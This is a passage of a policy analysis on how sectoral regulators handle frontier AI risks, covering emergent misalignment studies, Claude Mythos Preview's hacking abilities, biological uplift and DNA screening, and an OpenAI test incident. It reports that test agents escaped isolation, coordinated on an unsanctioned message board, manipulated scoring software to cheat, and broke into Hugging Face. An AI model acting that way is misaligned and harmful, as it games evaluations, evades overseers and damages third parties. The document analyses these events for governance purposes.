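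Premise 2 could therefore hold even if Schaeffer and colleagues are completely right about metrics. For the same reason, a proven jump wouldn't establish the premise. Only reliable forecasts of a new model's hazards would refute it, and the best evidence for such forecasts so far covers small models and abilities chosen in advance. The premise therefore has real support, but forecasting is a young science, and better forecasts would weaken that support.

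### Training in one field can change behaviour in others

The emergence dispute is about skill. Researchers have also found that a model's conduct can change in fields that its developer never touched.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, all of them programming help in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some answers included malicious advice, and some asserted that AI should enslave humans. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions.

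Training on the same amount of secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Since insecure code alone wasn't enough, it seems to matter that the assistant in the examples was quietly harming the person it was meant to help.

The effect also occurs outside programming. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the model's score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran repaired part of the damage, but the rate of misaligned answers stayed above 20%.

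A financial regulator examining a model like this one would find the reckless investment advice and could order a bank to stop using it, but would have no reason to test the model's answers about medicine or chemistry. A health regulator might see strange medical answers but have no way to trace them to a set of financial examples. Both would be doing their jobs properly, but only someone who could examine the training data and test the model on every subject would see the connection between the two findings.

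How much this matters depends on who trained the model. If a software company trains a model on bad lending advice and sells it only to lenders, the hidden change in its medical answers harms no patients, and the financial regulator sees all the relevant effects. But if an upstream developer adds one careless set of examples to a model that hospitals, schools and banks all use, the effects reach all three sectors.

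Misalignment also spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the amount of misalignment varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is some evidence against premise 2, because it means part of the damage is foreseeable. But only people with access to the model's internals could make that prediction.

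### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

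The blog post *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's security researchers as describing these capabilities, which nobody had explicitly trained, as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If they are right, Mythos Preview is close to a textbook case for premise 2, because the developer set out to make the model better at programming and also made it very good at breaking into computer systems.

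Outsiders cannot easily check this account, because much of the training data is private. An ability that nobody aimed for may also have been predictable. For example, finding a flaw in a program is much like understanding it, so a model that improves at one will probably improve at the other.

The test results fit the arithmetic of long tasks reasonably well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports scores on CyberGym, a test in which a model must reproduce known flaws from a description. Mythos Preview scored 0.83, a solid but not dramatic improvement on the 0.67 scored by its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Turning a flaw into a working attack takes more steps. When Anthropic had tried this on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos Preview could in many cases develop the flaws it discovered into working attacks. These are different tests, and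 Anthropic did not present them as an example of the 20-step pattern, so the fit is only suggestive.

Anthropic also tried to measure how far the model departed from the trend. It combined many test scores into one index and found that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the series. The new model's score was very uncertain because most available tests were too easy for it, so even after building the model, Anthropic could not say precisely how large the improvement was.

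Anthropic did have some warning, because early signs during training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities. The company held a 24-hour internal review before giving staff wide access on 24 February, and announced the model publicly six weeks later. Anthropic said that its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model from general release, and that it had chosen to do so because of what its tests found.

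### How the financial authorities responded

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest US banks on the day of the announcement, CBS News reported in *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*. A source told Reuters, whose report RTÉ carried, that the meeting was meant to ensure the banks knew about the danger and were taking steps to defend their systems. Officials encouraged the banks to run Mythos on their own systems, according to Financial Express in *US Banks urged to test Anthropic Claude Mythos by Trump administration*, but Anthropic decided which banks could do so. JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive could not attend the meeting, was the only bank among the partners Anthropic had named.

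Other countries followed quickly. That Friday the Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms, and the Bank of England planned to see the heads of banks and insurers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*. The Bank of Canada is the central bank, while the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions regulates Canada's banks. The Financial Stability Board, through which national authorities coordinate financial regulation, also received a briefing.

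A week after the meeting, the US Treasury was seeking access to Mythos to look for weaknesses, Semafor reported in *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic's Mythos model*. In a speech on 1 May, quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that officials would keep considering how to supervise banks as they learned more about the tool. Later that month the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks. Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, say the regulators wanted to give the banks time to strengthen their systems.

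This was a slightly unusual use of real supervisory power. Federal supervisors can examine a bank's security and order it to end unsafe practices, but they had no similar power over Anthropic.

| What US bank supervisors might want | Who could provide it | Could they order it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt repair of known flaws in a bank's systems | The bank | Yes |
| A report of a serious computer incident within 36 hours | The bank | Yes, under a standing rule |
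| A repair to a free operating system | Its maintainers | No |
| Access to Mythos for a bank or for the supervisor itself | Anthropic | No |
| A delay to wider release while banks make repairs | Anthropic | No |

The Bank Service Company Act makes the last two answers a little less certain, because a supervisor might claim that Anthropic was performing a service for a bank that used Mythos to check its software. Even then, the supervisor would have no obvious say over the model's release to anyone else. Bank supervisors also don't have the export control powers that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

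Representative Bill Foster asked federal regulators at a hearing which banks had the model, or how many, and they declined to say, according to Punchbowl News in *Regulators dodge Qs on megabanks, Mythos*. Their refusal is weak evidence that they did not know, since they may have been protecting the banks' confidentiality.

### The Federal Reserve's wait for access

The Federal Reserve lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos model for at least three months after warning the banks about it, according to a CNBC report of 21 July 2026, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). CNBC relied on Senate testimony that Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, gave on 15 July, 99 days after the meeting with the banks. Warsh said he had been asking for access to a range of new models for the Federal Reserve and other institutions. "We are not the deciders as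 to who has access," he told Senator Jack Reed. CNBC could not establish whether the Federal Reserve had obtained access between the hearing and the report, and the Federal Reserve declined to comment.

The wait looks worse given that other organisations did not have to wait. About 50 had the model at the start, and some had been using it for weeks before the announcement. On 2 June the company added about 150 more (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company set the conditions for joining, and on 6 October it replaced the arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

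CNBC's article probably overstates how vulnerable the Federal Reserve was while it lacked access to the new model. When Anthropic's partners found a flaw in a common operating system and its maintainers fixed it, the Federal Reserve could install the fix like everyone else. But it couldn't use the model to search its own private software for flaws, or test for itself the danger it had described to the banks. Being unable to test the danger may be the more serious problem for a supervisor, because the Federal Reserve was relying on the developer and the banks it supervises to understand the hazard.

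Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said no governance framework existed for dealing with such a model. The ECB supervises the largest banks in the euro area, so she can hardly have meant a lack of authority over banks.

### The episode as evidence against the premise

A sceptic can read the same events as a success for sectoral regulation. The authorities met the bank chiefs on the first day, using relationships and powers they already had. It's not clear that a model-level regulator would have called the meeting sooner.

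The hazard was also largely foreseeable. Britain's AI Security Institute had tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, and described Mythos Preview as a step up at a time when those abilities were already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises. The US government had named AI as a possible risk to financial stability in 2023. Someone who followed this work could have told a bank regulator in 2024 that models would soon be capable of dangerous hacking, and the regulator could have planned for it.

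This objection defeats the simplest version of premise 2, in which nobody has any idea what is coming. For cyber attacks, people correctly forecast the kind of danger years ahead. They had much less idea of when the advance would come, how large it would be or which company would make it. An agency needs those details to decide when to stop planning and act.

The speed of the response depended on Anthropic, which had been talking to US officials about the model and had kept it from the public. A less observant or less responsible developer could have put the same capabilities on sale on 7 April, and attackers would already have been using them when the bank chiefs met. Requiring developers to report such findings would reduce this reliance on luck. It would be a much smaller step than full licensing, although a public body would still have to receive and understand the reports.

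The correct forecast also described a kind of danger without tying it to a sector. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell told its clients in *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) that Mythos Preview's capabilities posed risks for all companies. A flaw in a common operating system exposes a hospital or a water company as much as a bank. If officials had known in 2024 exactly what the model would be able to do, they would have had to warn nearly every regulator in the country, and the bank regulators would have had no special claim to lead.

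They could have warned nearly every regulator anyway, and this is perhaps the most practical answer to premise 2. A regulator can prepare for a type of damage without knowing which model or person will cause it. Bank supervisors already expect banks to keep tested backups and to recover quickly from an attack, which helps against any intruder. But those precautions don't prevent the theft of customers' data, and software maintainers whom no bank supervisor oversees had to repair the flaws.

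## Biological weapons uplift and the agencies that each hold part of it

Premise 3 is that biological uplift escapes sectoral regulators, even though sectoral regulation seems better suited to biological weapons than to cyber attacks. The United States has agencies with expertise in dangerous pathogens, and some of them can stop a laboratory from working with those pathogens.

### From intention to harm

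Someone who wants to cause an outbreak has to know what to do, obtain materials and equipment, succeed in the laboratory, and release the pathogen. The harm then depends on how fast doctors and health officials notice and respond. American law has controls at several of these stages, written at different times for different purposes.

| Stage | Authority | Legal trigger | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
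| Knowledge | Commerce Department, through export controls | Sending controlled know-how abroad, or sharing it with a foreign national, if it is not already public | A licence |
| Materials | Commerce Department, through export controls | Exporting listed pathogens or equipment, or any item the exporter knows is for a biological weapon | A licence, which it can refuse |
| Materials | Federal research funders, through gene synthesis screening | Taking federal money for life sciences research | Buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that check orders and customers |
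| Materials and laboratory work | Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) | Possessing, using or transferring a pathogen or toxin on an official list | Registration, background checks on staff, security plans, inspections |
| Any stage, including release | FBI | Evidence of a crime, such as acquiring a pathogen for use as a weapon | Searches and seizures under a warrant, arrests |
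| Response | Department of Health and Human Services | An outbreak or attack, though it stockpiles medicines beforehand | Quarantine and other emergency measures |

The Select Agent Program comes closest to an ordinary licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the programme covers only certain pathogens and toxins, and that no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond those in the programme.

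Much of the remaining oversight depends on federal funding. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, ends federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in specified ways. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy encourages but does not require institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight.

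### Where a model's advice falls

Suppose a man in Ohio with no laboratory or research grant asks a general chatbot how to carry out a biological attack, and it gives him useful advice. The Select Agent Program doesn't apply because he hasn't possessed a listed pathogen, and the screening rules don't apply because he hasn't ordered any DNA. Export controls don't apply because nothing has left the country, and they don't cover published information anyway. The health authorities have no outbreak to respond to.

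The FBI could investigate him if it learned of the conversation, and could get a warrant to read it. It has less power over the developer. Federal law makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the pupil does. A company whose software answers millions of questions will rarely know that a user intends such a crime. That law also sets no limit on what a developer's models are able to teach.

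The newer biosecurity policies also generally don't cover AI models themselves. The July research policy applies when someone proposes to create a dangerous pathogen that a computer helped to design. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including developing software that designs new pathogens, unless a country or institution of concern is involved. The White House science office will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology develop together. The policy doesn't mention any power for this group to issue orders, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) calls it an oversight body. The November 2026 screening policy puts duties on DNA suppliers and their customers but, according to the Congressional Research Service, "not necessarily" on AI model developers.

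Some rules outside this federal system do cover a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which it defines to include expert-level help with a biological weapon. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists biological weapons among them. Both are the kind of model-level rule that is needed according to premise 4. Neither gives a biosecurity agency power over developers, so the sectoral gap remains.

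The law on nuclear weapons restricts knowledge itself. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. A model that worked out part of a weapon design could therefore produce legally restricted information, and the Energy Department would have grounds to look into the model. Courts have barely tested how far this rule extends. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that relied on unclassified sources, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

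Copying this rule for biology would be difficult. Vaccine makers need many of the same facts about how viruses spread that an attacker would want, and journals have already published most of them. Lawmakers could try to restrict a small set of especially dangerous findings, but a general-purpose model learns from the whole literature and may help mainly by explaining ordinary methods to someone who couldn't otherwise follow them.

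### How much help models gave to novices

All this would matter little if models gave no useful help. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks between June and August 2025. At random, 77 were assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy.

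The participants received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

Four of the 77 people who could use AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). In a companion survey, biologists and practised forecasters had expected much higher rates, of 27% and 12%.

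With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial, and estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. People with models also had higher completion rates than people without them at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They did best at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

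What regulators should expect next depends on why the models didn't help more. One explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill, which people learn by watching and doing. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. But an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND found that the models often gave incorrect advice, Homeland Security News Wire reports. If a lack of practical skill was the main obstacle, better models might change little. Developers can correct bad advice, though, and have probably corrected some of it in newer models.

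The result therefore doesn't carry over to the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues say it may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial also tested novices working alone, whereas an attacker might have some training or work in a team. But an attacker would have to find materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided.

A newer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), recruited ten people without a science background for written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience for longer tasks on a computer. Such a study can measure whether models help people plan and answer difficult questions, but even a very large effect would not show whether the same people could do lab work such as keeping cells alive for a week.

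Developers have adopted safeguards before trials were conclusive. Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for stronger safeguards on any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. When the company released Claude Opus 4 that May, it applied those safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Some participants in the trial used models from the Opus 4 series that summer, so the trial came close to directly testing the concern behind Anthropic's decision. It found no large effect, but it was too small to show that the precaution was unnecessary.

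Developers also set these thresholds themselves, test their own models against them, and decide what follows. None of the federal authorities in the table could have told Anthropic in 2025 that it had set the threshold too high. The Congressional Research Service reports that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed a firmer arrangement in which frontier developers would test for catastrophic risks, publish the results, and answer to a government agency.

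### The argument for acting at the DNA supplier

On a rival view, most of this is right but premise 4 is false for biology, because advice harms nobody until someone makes something. Making a virus from its genetic sequence usually means buying synthetic DNA from a company or making it on a specialised machine. A supplier can check an order against known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse the order. The trial gives this view some support, since most of the novices failed in the laboratory however much advice they had.

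Screening also covers people who use foreign models. A regulator of American developers has little control over a model that a foreign company has released for anyone to download. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that China's AI industry relies more on open models, which are harder to govern through built-in safeguards.

The proposal has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and others in signing an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. AI companies have an interest in this rule, because DNA suppliers would bear the cost and the AI companies' own products would be unaffected. But leaders of the American companies that make the DNA also signed, according to the Foundation for American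 Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by one of the letter's organisers.

The suppliers' reasons are partly commercial. Gammack, an executive of a DNA company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a competitor that skips it may win the business. Voluntary standards can't remove that advantage, but a compulsory rule would.

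### What the law on screening requires

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, revised it in 2023, and then made screening a condition of federal funding. In a 2025 executive order, the government withdrew that requirement and promised a replacement.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must check its customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also report flagged orders and keep records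 for at least eight years. New machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

A researcher who violates the policy can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and the violation can count against their whole institution. But a company or individual with private money has no duty to use a certified supplier, and a supplier that sells only to such customers has little reason to get certified. A future president could also rewrite the policy, because Congress hasn't put it into law.

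Two bills would go further. S. 3741 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by DNA suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. It would also order a review of all federal biosecurity powers and a plan to close the gaps. Defenders of premise 4 have to show that piecemeal amendments like this one would fail. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress.

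Other governments are also moving toward synthesis screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses initiatives in Britain, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American rules on access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. In October 2024 Britain issued guidance asking suppliers to screen, but it isn't legally binding. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the EU if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

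### Why screening may need other layers

Biosecurity experts welcomed the November policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes their comments to the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the policy applies only within the United States and leaves other routes to a dangerous pathogen open. She called screening one tool among many, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

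The regulatory gap abroad is large. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and warns that customers could send their orders to countries with looser rules.

Campaigners for screening don't expect it to be complete either. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also helped pay for the trial. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second goal refers to the suppliers that screen, then meeting both at the minimum would mean only 72% of suppliers (0.8 × 0.9) would catch a dangerous order. The practical risk is probably lower than that suggests, because an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers are careless, and a refused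 order may lead to FBI involvement.

A second layer could reduce the remaining risk a good deal. Suppose a model's safeguards stop half of the people who need its help, and screening stops 72% of the rest. If the two layers fail independently, 14% get through both (0.5 × 0.28).

Model safeguards and supplier screening may not fail independently, which is the best reason to doubt that screening can replace rules for models. Screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats, and AI can design sequences that don't. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned proteins evaded screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. The quick fix offers only limited reassurance,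 because it depended on the people who found the weakness reporting it. Screening gets harder as models improve, so a policy that relies on suppliers still has to keep track of what models can do.

An AI developer may see weeks of questions that make a user's purpose obvious, while a supplier sees only an order, perhaps from a customer with a plausible address. The developer could refuse to help or alert the police long before anyone places an order.

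But safeguards in models can also be bypassed. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that people had got around its biological safeguards, including some meant to keep out users in certain regions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the company described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. If researchers with ordinary purposes can get past the safeguards, a determined attacker might too. The safeguards also seem to obstruct legitimate work, a drawback that the simple calculation leaves out.

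Whether the weak reading holds for biology depends on where the risk is easiest to reduce. If it is easiest to reduce when DNA is ordered, the main gap is in a sectoral law, and Congress can close it by extending the November policy to private buyers. If it is easiest to reduce by controlling the model's advice, no federal biosecurity agency has the power to do so. The evidence so far favours tackling DNA orders first. Mid-2025 models gave novices modest help at most, and a compulsory screening rule would cover DNA buyers whichever AI model they used. This is a judgment about priorities, and it could change if a new trial found that current models let far more novices finish the work. Rules for developers would still be useful because the two controls catch different mistakes.

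### Models built for biology

Some AI models are trained on DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and generate new sequences for scientists to make and test. These models complicate both the argument that AI risks fit no sectoral regulator and the case against it.

Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models of this sort from their definition of frontier AI, even those with dangerous capabilities. They reasoned that more targeted rules would better suit a model built to make pathogens more harmful, because its maker would have intended or at least foreseen the harm. Premise 2 has little force here, since the developer of a model trained on viral genomes knows which agency should take an interest in it.

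The capabilities have become more serious since 2023. The Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria and might lead to new treatments. The Congressional Research Service cautions that someone still has to make and test a design to learn whether it works, and that many designs may not work.

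The obvious agencies haven't been assigned to regulate biological AI models, which is a difficulty for defenders of sectoral regulation. The July policy doesn't restrict the development of such models in most cases, and the November policy covers what people order. An intended-use trigger like the FDA's would work well here, because developers build these models specifically for biology. Congress could tell a biosecurity agency to review any model intended for designing viruses, and the agency might ask developers to leave dangerous data out of training, which some already do voluntarily. Universities build many of these models, so even a condition on federal grants would cover a fair number of them.

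The usual triggers proposed by advocates of a model-level regulator would miss specialised biological models. Such a model generally needs far less computing power than the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed bill, and a university laboratory wouldn't meet a spending threshold of a billion dollars a year on AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order tried to solve this with a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, set at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

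A biosecurity agency with power over specialised models would still not control how people get to use them. These models are hard to operate without training, but a general-purpose model can increasingly operate them for an untrained user. General-purpose models have also begun to run experiments. The Hindustan Times describes a project in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, although people still had to keep the laboratory running. An agency could require the design tool's provider and the laboratory to check their users, but both might then see a legitimate account with an AI model working through it. The general-purpose model's developer would be best placed to notice what the user had asked for, and the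 agency would have no power over that developer.

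## Loss of control and harm before a model has any regulated use

Loss of control, unlike a biological attack, does not require an attacker outside the AI company. It could happen while the system is still being trained or tested, when its only users may be the company's own staff.

Use-based rules handle this risk worst, because they apply only once a model has a regulated use, which it does not yet have and may never have. For example, if a developer keeps a model for its own research, the FDA has no product with an intended use to examine. A model-based or entity-based rule could apply from the first day of training, unless legislators tie it to release.

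A model can be more dangerous before release than after it. Developers often test a model with its safeguards switched off to find out the most it can do. After the incident described below, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside a test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ordinary users get. The experiments were the company's own, and some were preliminary. If the results are roughly right, a regulator whose powers began at release would be examining the model in its safer condition.

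### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line, and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from these tests broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

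Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold with more safeguards, played a smaller part. OpenAI thinks the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

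METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* how about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. In the investigators' account, which differs slightly from OpenAI's on the motive, the agents had found a cheat that worked on every task within four hours, and they then spent days learning how the scoring software worked so that it would accept the cheat.

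These are the main dates in OpenAI's technical report, with the date on which the company published it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team notices some of this at around the same time. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to the cyber test and advise that it need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline. |
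| 7 July | Cyber tests resume. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

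The break-in came 14 days after the alert of 27 June. On 6 July, OpenAI's staff told the maker of the compromised software about a flaw in it, but OpenAI's account of those weeks mentions no warning to a public authority. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly describes a failure to act on several warnings.

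### What each authority knew and could order

The table shows how several public bodies with some connection to the incident learned of it, whether anyone had a duty to tell them, and what they could have demanded of OpenAI.

| Authority | How it learned | Duty to tell it | What it could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July | No general duty | Searches and seizures, with a warrant |
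| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Unclear | None that clearly applied | Nothing, for a private company |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Unclear | None, on the state's reading | Nothing (it receives reports) |
| European Commission | Unclear | Possibly, for GPT-5.6 Sol | Safeguards, limits on sale in the EU and fines, but only from 2 August |
| State attorneys general | Public announcements, at the latest | None | Documents, while changes in conduct need a court |
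| Congress | Public announcements, at the latest | None | Testimony and documents |

The FBI had the clearest authority over the break-in, since breaking into a computer is a crime in any industry. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face said in its 16 July announcement that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI noticed its agents' attack only well after the FBI had been alerted, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The FBI declined to comment to Combs (2026) for *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

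But the FBI investigates crimes and doesn't supervise experiments, so it could not have told OpenAI in June to isolate its tests better. Even afterwards, a prosecutor would have difficulty, because the main federal offence requires intentional access to a computer, and OpenAI's staff apparently did not know their agents were accessing one. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Investigators understand computer intrusions, but they have less experience working out why a model under test behaved as it did.

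In July an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with "law enforcement and other government authorities", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The spokesperson didn't name the authorities, so the statement doesn't show whether OpenAI told CISA or the European Commission.

CISA knows a great deal about intrusions, but it mostly advises private companies, and its binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA, but the rules implementing it had not taken effect by early 2026. That duty also falls mainly on the organisation attacked, which in this case had already gone to the police.

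The European Commission comes closer to what premise 4 calls for. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but its duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI had not released the research model. The Commission has a better argument that the duties cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell. It gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in.

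California's frontier AI law did not cover the incident. Under the law, loss of control is reportable if it results in death or bodily injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The agents injured nobody. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident fell below the reporting threshold. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026).

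State attorneys general have wider powers but used them after the event. In August a group of states demanded that OpenAI cease and desist from this kind of testing until it could show that it was in control. A letter like that isn't an order. Alabama then opened an investigation and issued a subpoena under its consumer protection law, reports Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. (The Federal Trade Commission has also been investigating AI developers.)

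Congress can demand evidence and rewrite the law. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and called its leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). But a senator's inquiry would probably not catch a faulty test in time.

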